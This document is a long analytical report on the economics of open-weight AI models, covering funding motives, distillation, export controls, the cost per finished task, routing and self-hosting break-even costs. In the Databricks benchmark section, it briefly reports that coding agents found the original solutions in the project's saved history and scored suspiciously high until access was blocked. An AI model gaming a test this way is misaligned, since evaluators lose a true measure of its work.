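Open-weight models will stay within a few months of the leaders only if companies keep paying to train them, and most companies that do hope to earn the money from something else.

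Cloud companies and chipmakers give away models because they sell computing. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that companies need to run any model, while Amazon rents out the machines. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. A good free model would also make Amazon less dependent on the developers whose proprietary models it resells. Cloud companies and chipmakers are probably the most dependable sponsors, because they can afford to train models and they profit when others use them. However, their models have not been the best, and Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released.

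Alibaba sells cloud computing too, but it keeps more of its models proprietary. According to Epoch's records, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in July 2025, and two months later sold the much larger Qwen3-Max only through its API. Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in spring 2026, was also available only as a service. The free models bring developers to Qwen, and some of those developers later pay for the proprietary ones.

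OpenAI has been even more careful to protect its sales. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. The free model scored 141 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a wider gap than the average between open-weight and proprietary leaders in early 2026. Customers with sensitive data or tight budgets could run the free model themselves, but it was not a substitute for OpenAI's main product.

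Startups use open releases to win customers for related services. Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling, sells a service for post-training open-weight models. Mistral, a French developer, sells European companies models that they can run themselves. In October, it published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

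Moonshot publishes its weights partly because it lacks computers, a shortage that forced it to pause new subscriptions after launching K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that doing so lets other companies use their own computers to serve customers that Moonshot cannot. Moonshot still keeps a short head start, since it began selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

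But independent hosts can take most of the income. Fireworks, one of these hosts, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. It owes a model's developer nothing if the licence is permissive. This is why Moonshot put commercial limits in K3's licence and has tried to get a share of the big cloud companies' hosting income. K3 is still free for companies that run it for their own staff, but Moonshot no longer wants it to be free for resellers.

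Z.ai depends on investors. In January 2026 it became the first large Chinese AI developer to list its shares, in Hong Kong. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. By mid-July its market value was about $65 billion, some 600 times that revenue. Investors evidently expect sales to grow enormously, but they can change their minds quickly, as they did when Z.ai's shares fell 35% around K3's launch. Z.ai has already raised its API prices by about 40% with GLM 5.1 and roughly doubled the price of its coding subscriptions, according to *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

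DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early research, so it had less need to earn money from its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that publishing its work earned the company respect and helped it attract engineers. Reputation matters a great deal to a small company that competes with Alibaba and ByteDance for engineers. But DeepSeek was still losing money in 2026, and on 16 August it raised the price of its output tokens by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Mozilla says this was the first time an open-weight developer had raised its list price, though Z.ai did so earlier.

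Governments have their own reasons to encourage open models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States should therefore have leading ones. Such policy makes a ban less likely and may bring developers some public money and computing, but it doesn't pay for a training run on the scale of K3.

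### Meta's change of policy

Meta gave away its best language models for longer than any other large company. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not reduce its income. He also wanted to keep competitors from controlling a technology Meta needed, as Apple had controlled what Meta could build on phones. A widely used free model would also weaken the companies that hoped to charge for one.

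A year later, after Llama 4 disappointed, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta released its next leading model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary product in April 2026. It scored 155 on Epoch's index, one point below GPT-5.4.

Meta published Llama 3.1 in 2024 even though, by Raschka's measure, it was only 71 days behind the leaders. That counts against the idea that Meta later closed its models because they had become good enough to sell. Rising costs are at least as plausible a reason, along with the realisation that rivals could build on Meta's work. DeepSeek and others had also taken over keeping models cheap, and Meta benefited from that without paying for it.

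Meta then partly reversed itself with Muse Spark Open, after Chinese models had largely replaced Llama in American companies. It now seems to decide model by model whether to release the weights.

### What could slow the supply

Training a model that follows the leaders has taken much less computing than training a leading one. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 calculations to train V4 Pro in 2026. That is less than half of its estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, and about a seventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. This is why companies with revenues in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars have been able to keep competing.

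Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a developer can make up for having little computing power. It can invent better methods and collect better data faster than its rivals, reproduce their inventions, or train on text that their models produce. Only the first could put it ahead. The other two help it catch up, but they work less well the closer it gets, since there is less left to copy. This is a good reason to doubt that open-weight models will keep doubling every 3.9 months until they overtake proprietary ones.

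Proprietary developers want to stop distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Their terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Since its first reasoning model, OpenAI has also shown users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its advantage. These measures have had limited success, and R1 came out 130 days after that first model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and argues that K3's weak results in computer security fit the accusation. Distillation could explain those results, because Anthropic's safeguards block much security work and so leave less of it to copy, but so could Moonshot training K3 less on security.

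Nobody outside these companies knows how much open models depend on distillation to catch up. If they depend on it heavily, proprietary developers could lengthen the lag within a generation or two of models by getting better at detecting suspicious customers, or by keeping their best models for internal use or a few trusted partners, as Anthropic already does with Mythos.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Open release helps with running K3, because American and European hosts can use chips that Moonshot could not buy, but it does not help with training. CFR also raises the possibility that American developers will pull away by using their own models to speed up research. That would favour whoever has the best models and the most machines to run them on.

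The newest threat to open models is a set of export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open releases or research papers, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and APIs. Exports of open-source technology would get a simpler licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

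The exemption protects companies that already use Kimi or DeepSeek. New releases are less certain, because officials can refuse or delay even a simple licence. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export, and China gains influence when foreign companies build on its models, so a general halt seems unlikely. If one came, existing copies of K3.1 Pro would keep working but fall further behind each day. Companies that wanted a newer model would have to wait for Ergo's successors or another Western open model, and in December the best of those was about three months behind Kimi.

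## What a finished task costs and why companies pay more

In the summer of 2025, OpenRouter's customers could rent open-weight models that scored nearly as well as proprietary ones for about a sixth of the price, but they still sent four-fifths of their tokens to proprietary models. Nagle and Yue (2025) called this a puzzle in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* and estimated how much customers could have saved, but stressed that the customers weren't necessarily making a mistake. Prices and test scores leave out much of what a company pays for, including the work of fixing problems when a model fails.

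### A discount that few customers took

Nagle, a researcher at MIT, also worked for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Yue is at Georgia Tech. They collected daily prices and token counts for each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, then matched them with test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena. On average, open-weight models had 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Proprietary models cost about six times as much as open-weight ones by one measure and about eight times as much by another. The second measure is the source of the $1.86 and 23 cents that Taboga cites.

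The gap in test scores was much smaller. Weighted by use, open-weight models scored 90% as high as proprietary ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and 83% as high on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But a ratio of scores can make a gap in reliability look small. If a proprietary model answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, an open-weight model with 90% of that score answers 81 correctly and so makes 19 mistakes instead of ten.

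Nagle and Yue then used a regression to compare models with similar prices and test scores. Open-weight models received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than comparable proprietary ones in July 2025. This is a correlation, and it was no longer statistically significant when they let the effect of test scores differ between the two kinds of model. In one individual comparison, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench at about a tenth of the price.

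Nagle and Yue estimated the savings by looking for a cheaper, higher-scoring open-weight model to replace each proprietary model in each week of that summer. Where they found one, they assumed that all of the proprietary model's tokens moved to it. Spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose among suitable replacements. Applying the median saving of 71% to the whole market, they estimated that companies could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

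That total is very uncertain. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and its customers may not be typical. Nagle and Yue also estimated the market at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025 and projected $35.1 billion for the full year, which would require spending in the second half to be about three times as high as in the first. Most importantly, they assumed that the replacement model would use as many tokens as the original, but tests on real work have since shown that token use can differ greatly between models.

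### Why customers might have paid more

Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations but could not measure how much each one mattered. Some are good reasons to pay more. Standard tests may miss qualities that matter at work, such as how often a model invents facts. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model, or it may want a large supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong.

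Companies may also pay more because they haven't heard of a better model, or because nobody will blame them for choosing a famous supplier. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. That belief is mistaken, because publishing a model's weights does not publish the data its users send to it.

In July 2026, the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger offered a different explanation, that most companies were still at an early stage of adopting AI. A company still working out what AI can do for it benefits from the most capable general model. Once it understands a task well and performs it many times a day, speed, cost and control matter more. Wladawsky-Berger cited Jesse Zhang, chief executive of Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer service and runs about 90% of its work on open-weight models. Customers will not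 wait eight seconds for each reply, and Zhang said Decagon chose open-weight models mainly because it needed small, fast models trained for its exact task. He said the savings were secondary.

This is close to Iz Beltagy's view, which fits poorly with Ramp's payment data for businesses in general. The view is more plausible for customer service, where questions repeat and the volume is very high. Decagon may be ahead of other companies, or its work may suit small models unusually well.

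By November 2026, open-weight models handled most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so much of the puzzle had disappeared there. The average price gap had not changed much, so larger discounts cannot explain most of the shift. Better models for agents probably explain more of it, along with buyers' growing familiarity with open weights. But most of the work was new, so the customers Nagle and Yue studied may not have changed their minds.

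In the wider market, the companies Menlo surveyed in September 2026 had almost the same open-weight shares of tokens and spending as OpenRouter had a year earlier. It is still unclear whether these companies will follow OpenRouter's customers within a year or two, or whether they have better reasons to stay with proprietary models.

### The cost of failure

A company that wants to compare two models needs to know what a finished task costs with each. For one attempt per task, the expected cost is:

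expected cost = token cost + (chance of failure × cost of catching and repairing a failure)

In a hypothetical case, an expensive model costs $2.00 in tokens per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while a cheap one costs $0.25 and succeeds 85% of the time. The table shows the expected cost of a task for three possible costs of failure.

| Cost of catching and repairing a failure | Expensive model | Cheap model |
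|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $2.25 | $1.00 |
| $17.50 | $2.88 | $2.88 |
| $50.00 | $4.50 | $7.75 |

The cheap model saves $1.75 in tokens but fails ten percentage points more often, so it is the better choice only when a failure costs less than $17.50 ($1.75 ÷ 0.10). That is ten and a half minutes of an employee's time at $100 an hour. Correcting a mislabelled support ticket takes less time than that, but finding a subtle fault in a payment system could take days, so a company can rationally pay eight times as much for a model that is only somewhat more reliable.

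Once a model is very cheap, its reliability matters much more than a further discount, which also helps explain why better open-weight models may have won more work than cheaper ones. If the cheap model's price fell by another 80%, to $0.05, the break-even cost of a failure would rise only from $17.50 to $19.50. If its success rate rose from 85% to 90% instead, the break-even cost would double to $35.

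The calculation changes when software can check the result. Suppose automatic tests catch every failure at almost no cost, and the company gives only the failed tasks to the expensive model. The average token cost per task is $0.55 ($0.25 + 0.15 × $2.00). If the expensive model can do everything the cheap one can, the company still completes 95% of its tasks, for little more than a quarter of the price of using only the expensive model. Programming suits this approach because programmers already write tests. The approach works less well for legal advice or a sales forecast, where a person may have to read every answer to find the bad ones.

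### What Databricks found on its own code

Databricks measured the cost of finished programming tasks in July 2026. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues built the test in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* from changes that the company's engineers had recently made to its software. They selected self-contained changes written by people and rewrote each description to state the problem without revealing the solution.

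Each AI agent worked on the code until it declared the task finished. The researchers then ran tests that the agent had not seen, and counted the task as a success only if the code passed. They did not use another AI model as a judge, because they had found that this rewarded answers that merely sounded right. Some early scores were suspiciously high. The agents could find the engineers' original solutions in the project's saved history, so the researchers blocked access to it.

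Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 on quality and cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8. This saving of about a third is much smaller than the average gap in token prices between open-weight and proprietary models. GLM 5.2 is one of the more expensive open-weight models, but a buyer who expected to save 80% or 90% on every task would still have overestimated the saving.

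Two models can also be statistically tied and still differ by a small amount that matters. If GLM 5.2 failed three percentage points more often than Opus 4.8, saving 66 cents per task would be worthwhile only if a failure cost less than $22. The gap between the two models was much larger on CAISI's harder, unpublished test of rewriting programs. Gaba and colleagues concluded that GLM 5.2 could handle even their most difficult tasks, but they had chosen tasks that were clearly described and confined to a few parts of the software.

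The test also showed that token prices can be misleading even between models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet worked for longer and used 1.9 times as many tokens, so each task cost $2.09 with Sonnet, more than with Opus. Sonnet also completed only 81% of tasks, compared with 87% for Opus.

The cost of a task also depended on the harness, the software around a model that gives it files, runs its commands and returns the results. Gaba and colleagues ran the same models in the developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and in a simpler one called Pi. Quality did not differ, but the cost per task sometimes differed by more than a factor of two, mostly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text at each step. Some companies could therefore save more by changing the harness than by moving from Opus to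 GLM.

Databricks has an interest in these results, because it rents out GLM 5.2 and sells a gateway for using many models. But its test is more useful than price lists to a company choosing a coding model, and other companies can build similar tests from their own past work. In August, *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale*, by Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues, reported that the payments company Stripe had tested Claude Opus 4.7 and found it cost more than Opus 4.6 without being meaningfully better. Stripe decided not to offer it to its engineers.

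### Switching and support

Switching models takes work even when the code needs only a small change. Engineers have to test the new model on the company's own tasks, rewrite instructions that suited the old one, and watch for new kinds of mistakes. Security and legal staff may also have to approve a new supplier.

Suppose a failure in the invented example costs $5, so the cheap model saves $1.25 per task. If testing and switching take 200 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the company must complete 16,000 tasks to recover the $20,000. A small firm with 500 suitable tasks a month would need 32 months, and both models would be out of date by then. A company that runs 16,000 tasks a day would recover the money in one day. Heavy users therefore have good reason to switch first, and many other companies have good reason to ignore discounts that look very large.

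Wendell and colleagues describe how a harness can make it harder to switch models. Proprietary developers increasingly design their models and harnesses to work together, and programmers get used to a particular harness. If moving to a cheaper model means giving up that harness, it can tie a company to one developer even though the models are easy to exchange. Some companies avoid this by putting a common interface over several harnesses, so programmers keep the same tool when the model changes. Databricks makes one such interface, called Omnigent.

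Companies may also pay more for help when something goes wrong. A support contract gives a company someone to call during a failure, and an indemnity is a supplier's promise to cover certain legal losses, such as those from a copyright claim over the model's output. Large proprietary developers offer indemnities to business customers, with conditions. A company that downloads an open-weight model under the MIT licence gets no warranty from the model's developer.

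A company using an open-weight model may be able to buy similar protection from a host. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that hosts may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. The company must then assess another supplier and manage another set of data-privacy terms. That protection may be worth more than the savings on tokens to a hospital or a bank, but a startup summarising its own meeting notes may not need it.

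### How routing works

Routing lets a company use a cheap model for tasks where failures cost little and an expensive one where they cost more. Databricks found a clear opportunity for routing in its own records. About a quarter of the work its engineers gave to coding agents was simple and around 60% was of medium difficulty, but the agents used the most expensive models by default.

The main difficulty in routing is judging how hard a task is before work on it begins. In *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, Mathur, Zhou and colleagues explain how Databricks' router did this when the company introduced it in August 2026. A small, fast model read the request and labeled it by which part of the software needed to change, what evidence the user had supplied (such as an error message) and whether the repair looked confined to one place. The router defaulted to a medium-sized model, but chose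 a stronger one if the labels suggested a hard task or a cheaper one if they suggested an easy task. The agent kept the chosen model for the whole session.

Caching makes it expensive to choose a model again at every step. Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of text while using Claude Opus 5. Reading them again from the cache costs five cents, at a tenth of the normal input price of $5 per million. A cheaper model that charges $1 per million has no cached copy, so reading the same text costs the full ten cents. Reading the text in the first step after the switch therefore costs twice as much, even though the new model's list price is a fifth of the old one's.

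Some products avoid the problem by using two models. Wendell and colleagues describe an Anthropic tool in which a cheap model does the work and calls a stronger one for guidance when it gets stuck. In Devin Fusion, from the software company Cognition, the expensive model controls the task and assigns simpler parts to a cheaper one.

Smart Routing did better than any single model on Databricks' internal coding test and cost 35% less per task than Claude Opus 5. On public tests, it matched Opus 5 and cost 56% less. Databricks sells the router and ran the tests itself, so other companies should expect different savings. The router chooses among proprietary and open-weight models. Databricks' *Smart Routing for coding agents* gives GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 as an example. The savings therefore support using several models, but only partly support using open weights.

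Mathur and colleagues acknowledged the router's weaknesses. Test tasks come with clear descriptions, but real users often begin with a vague complaint and later use the same session for something else, after the router has already made its choice. They called the opening message of an interactive session the worst time to make that choice.

Databricks soon responded by limiting Smart Routing to choosing models for subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of a task. The change took effect on 5 November, according to its *Unity Gateway release notes* (2026). An agent writes a subagent's instructions, so they are usually more precise than a person's first message. Databricks now reports costs up to 70% lower in internal tests, but that is the best result, so it is not comparable with the earlier 35%. It has also paused the feature for Codex. Routing saves money on well-defined work,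 but a company cannot yet rely on it to choose the right model for every employee request.

### Price, capability and cheap proprietary models

If companies choose models by the cost of a finished task, the open-weight share should rise when open-weight models improve and fall when proprietary developers offer something cheaper. Both happened on OpenRouter in 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, as stronger open-weight models came out, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to popular proprietary models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and inexpensive coding model. Björkegren cites their work as evidence that open-weight models compete with proprietary ones on price and capability.

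The size of the rise is doubtful. The same paper's introduction puts the open-weight share consistently below 30%, and Nagle and Yue found 15% to 30% on the same platform that summer. The timing also doesn't prove that Grok took customers from open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate drop in the use of other leading models when Grok came out, so part of the fall may reflect new work that went straight to Grok.

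They also estimated how customers respond to prices by comparing hosts that rent out the same open-weight model. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. But OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so customers did not make all of those choices themselves. The estimate also covers only competition between hosts of the same model, so it is little help in predicting how many customers would leave Claude for Kimi if Kimi became cheaper.

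In late 2025, programmers used models with an average score of 0.51 on Artificial Analysis' index, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. The best model scored above 0.7, but about nine-tenths of all tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Most customers were already settling for a model well below the best, and many of those models were proprietary.

After its July test, Databricks decided to send more of its engineers' simple work to models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 Mini, both proprietary. This strengthens the objection that proprietary developers can also sell companies cheap models for routine work.

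Nagle and Yue's figures support the objection too. They calculated that total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1% to 3.5% if users of open-weight models had instead used the cheapest proprietary model with an equal or better score. Open-weight models accounted for about 4% of spending, so their users' own bills would have risen by roughly a quarter to four-fifths, which is substantial but much less than the average price gap suggests. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could have made some of the estimated savings by moving to newer, cheaper proprietary models.

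Open-weight models do have an advantage over small proprietary ones, because many hosts can compete to rent out the same model. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts and Claude Sonnet 4 from five services, which all charged the same price. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, a given host changed its price for an open-weight model in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for proprietary models.

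Despite that competition, open-weight models lost share to Grok in 2025, if Demirer and colleagues are right about the cause. OpenAI's price cuts may also have stopped the rise in the open-weight share at Databricks in the autumn of 2026. On OpenRouter, however, open-weight models won most of the tokens in 2026, even though cheap proprietary models were also available. Small proprietary models can do much of the same routine work, but to keep it, their developers will probably have to match the prices of hosts that did not pay to train the models they rent out.

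## What cheap hosted inference does to self-hosting

A company that chooses an open-weight model must also decide whether to run it in-house or rent it from a hosting provider. People often conflate the two decisions because some of the best-known advantages of open weights, such as keeping data in-house, belong mainly to companies that run the model themselves. The rise in open-weight use on Vercel and OpenRouter came from renting. Low hosted prices make open-weight models more attractive and self-hosting harder to justify, so demand for open-weight models can grow while demand for self-hosting shrinks.

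### Why hosts can charge less

Much of a host's advantage comes from batching, or working on many customers' requests at once. To produce each token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Once it has read the weights, it can use them for dozens of answers in little more time than for one.

A host can also keep its machines busy for more of the day. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied traffic on AI Ping, a Chinese service that connects customers to many hosts. Requests were lowest between six and eight in the morning and peaked in mid-afternoon. A self-hosting company with staff in one country has to buy enough machines for its afternoon peak, and many of them sit idle at night. A host with customers on several continents can fill those hours with requests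 from other time zones.

Caching saves work too, but it favours hosts less, because a company that runs its own model can also use SGLang, a free program with a built-in cache. According to *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026), a report by the investment firm Activant, SGLang's creators measured up to 6.4 times as much output when requests shared long openings.

Hosts spread their engineering costs over far more tokens than a single company could. Together AI, which has more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, employs 15 to 20 people to write and tune the small programs that run directly on GPUs. Yet Vickery and Sarracino's interviews suggest that such custom software is only about 10% better than free alternatives for unmodified models, though the gap is wider for models that customers have trained further. A host's main advantage is therefore probably its traffic,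 which a company cannot get by hiring better engineers.

### The break-even calculation

Three numbers determine what self-hosted tokens cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a machine's full output that it produces. Suppose a machine costs $24 an hour and can produce 36 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.67 at full utilisation and $6.67 at 10%. If a host charges $1 per million tokens, the machine needs about 67% utilisation to match that price.

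*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured this effect on rented Nvidia H100 GPUs, which cost $6.98 an hour each. Patil, an engineer at the insurance company GEICO who did the research independently, ran Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model on one GPU, with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens per request.

| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Wait for the first token (slowest 1% of requests) |
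|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 | 39% | $0.79 | 0.08 seconds |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.26 seconds |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 1.0 seconds |
| 200 | 100% | $0.31 | 7.4 seconds |

One request per second is about 2.6 million requests a month. Even at that volume, the GPU produced only 4% of what it could, and each token cost 24 times as much as at full load. Most live products cannot achieve the lowest costs, because customers will not wait seven seconds for an answer to begin. With that wait limited to 0.3 seconds, the highest load that Patil tested successfully was 25 requests per second.

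Patil compared these costs with the prices of proprietary models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $15 per million output tokens. That comparison makes self-hosting look too good, because Llama 3.1 8B cannot do most of the work people give to Sonnet. Hosted open-weight models are a fairer comparison. The companies in Menlo's 2026 survey paid an average of 13 cents per million open-weight tokens, counting input and output together. Counted the same way, Patil's GPU costs about 12 cents per million at 25 requests per second. If it ran at that rate day and night, it would save about $300 a month, before the cost of staff to maintain it. Menlo's average also includes much larger models, so a host would probably charge less than 13 cents for Llama 3.1 8B.

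A company that pays half Patil's hourly price needs only half the utilisation to break even. Patil used Microsoft's standard rate, without the discount for a long commitment, and Solovey (2026), in *Your developers want a self-hosted LLM. Your CFO wants the math*, reports that H100 rental prices vary by a factor of 3.2. However, Patil's $6.98 covers only one GPU in a two-GPU machine and assumes that someone else pays for the other.

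Self-hosting can cost more than hosted inference even when a company buys the hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs two Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost a total of $30,000 and produce 139 million tokens a month. Over three years, the purchase alone comes to about $6 per million tokens. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) found hosts selling the same model for 20 to 65 cents per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. At those prices, a million output tokens and the three million input tokens that go with them cost $0.80 to $2.60.

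Idle time explains most of the difference. The monthly output in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* implies that the GPUs run for 176 hours a month (eight hours on each of 22 days), or 24% of the time. If they ran around the clock, the cost would fall to about $1.44 per million tokens, within the range that hosts charge.

Few companies seem to keep their machines that busy. In September 2026, 81% of the companies running AI in production told VentureBeat that the GPUs they used were idle at least half the time. The figure stayed between 77% and 81% in three monthly surveys with 385 respondents in total, according to *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. IntuitionLabs cites studies of large GPU clusters, one with more than 20,000 GPUs, in which utilisation was commonly below 60%. The share of GPU capacity in use, which is what matters for cost, may be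 lower still, because monitoring software can show a GPU as busy while it works on a single request, when it could be handling dozens, as Patil points out.

### Staff and memory

Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running models, lists people as a cost of self-hosting, separate from hardware and software. For a small installation, staff can easily cost more than the machine saves. If the $24-an-hour machine ran at full load all month, it would produce about 26 billion tokens and save $8,760 compared with a host that charged $1 per million. An engineer at $200,000 a year costs about $16,700 a month. Ten such machines would save $87,600 a month and might still need only one or two engineers, so self-hosting suits large operations much better than small ones.

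New hardware also became more expensive and harder to get in 2026. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce and raised the price of computers. IDC, a market research company, estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). Blake (*AI Hardware Survey*, 2026) reports that the shortage of the fast memory used in AI processors will probably last into mid-2027. Companies that ordered Nvidia's B200 processors in May 2026 faced a wait of 12 to 18 months.

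If higher memory prices raised the cost of the $24-an-hour machine by a quarter, to $30 an hour, it would have to be busy 83% of the time to match a hosted price of $1. Hosts also pay more for new machines, but they can spread the increase over more tokens. Companies that bought their hardware before the shortage have an advantage over both hosts and self-hosting companies that buy now.

### When self-hosting still pays

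How many tokens a company must use to justify its own machine depends on what it would otherwise buy. *Self-Hosting Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Digital Applied, puts the break-even point for one H100 at 256 million tokens a month compared with a proprietary API in the class of GPT-5, and at 5.7 billion, or 22 times as many, compared with a hosted version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. A company that uses a billion tokens a month could save money by moving from the proprietary API to its own machine, but it would save more by switching to hosted V4 Flash. It would probably get a better model, too, since a single H100 can run only fairly small ones.

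Arguments for self-hosting often leave out the option of paying a host to run an open-weight model. Knight (2026) reports in *GPUs alone won't carry enterprise AI pilots into production* that Brad Maltz, speaking at an event for Dell, which sells AI servers, said token bills and data sovereignty were pushing companies towards open-weight models and "AI factories". A high bill from a proprietary developer is a good reason to consider open-weight models, but it justifies buying servers only if the company has enough work for them to compete with a host's prices.

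Self-hosting is best suited to steady work. An insurer that reads millions of old claims can queue them to keep its machine busy, and it doesn't matter if an answer takes seven seconds to begin. In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil recommends considering self-hosting for steady, high-volume work and paying by the token for light or irregular work.

Small models are also good candidates for self-hosting because a company can run one on a single GPU, which is easier to keep busy than an eight-GPU server. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, sees the clearest benefits of open-weight models in narrow jobs such as sorting messages and finding personal information in documents. A model built for one of these jobs can often outperform a leading general model at a much lower cost. For broader work, the models that fit on a small machine are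 noticeably weaker. Mozilla found that the best model a company could run on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one for a single GPU scored 23 points below.

Some companies have little choice but to pay the extra cost of self-hosting if they want to use AI at all. A ship or a mine without a reliable connection needs a model on site, and some businesses cannot, for legal or contractual reasons, let their data leave their own machines.

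Spare hardware affects the calculation most. A company with idle GPUs has already paid for them, so the hourly cost in the formula falls to electricity, upkeep and staff time, unless it could sell or rent out the machines. The VentureBeat surveys suggest that companies have a lot of spare capacity, though they keep some of it for busy periods. 机器之心 explains that many companies bought GPUs because they feared a shortage, but their staff preferred models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the companies could not run on their own machines. Among respondents with idle GPUs who planned to adopt another platform, 90% were considering public clouds and model APIs, and 8% were considering more private machines.

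### How many companies run their own models

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how much open-weight work companies run themselves, and the results seem to conflict. In VentureBeat's September survey, 62 companies named the AI computing platforms they were considering for the next year. Only 8% were considering a GPU cluster in their own building or in rented data-centre space, and 5% a self-managed system built from open-source software, compared with 31% each for Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud. The self-hosting figures represent just five and three companies, and the question was about new platforms, so it missed companies that already run their own models and are content with their setup.

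Blake reports far more interest in a June survey by Broadcom, in which 56% of companies were running or planning production inference in a private cloud, a set of machines reserved for one organisation. Broadcom sells private-cloud software, and its figure includes companies that only plan to do this. It may also include companies running older kinds of AI, such as fraud detectors, rather than language models. The share of companies self-hosting open-weight language models is therefore probably much lower than 56%.

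Among 1,411 respondents to Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge in using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than proprietary ones. People who had given up on open models and those who still used them differed little on cost but more on operational problems. Larger companies were better than small ones at getting proprietary models into production, but not open ones, so Mozilla blames poor tools more than small budgets. A host takes over much of this operational work, which may be worth as much to some companies as the lower price.

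### Competition and whether the prices can last

OpenRouter had 78 inference providers at the start of its 2026 study and 131 at the end. Many of them sell the same models. OpenRouter makes its money from a fee of about 5%, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, so comparing hosts through it adds little to the bill.

But competition has not always lowered list prices. In late 2025, Li and colleagues found that most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models. Hosts differed much more in speed and reliability. Choosing among hosts still cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, from 7,355 yuan to 4,577. Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, which routes requests this way, and they did not check whether the cheaper answers were as good. By September 2026, some price differences were much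 larger. Doubleword charged about a fifth of DeepSeek's busy-hour price for V4 Flash.

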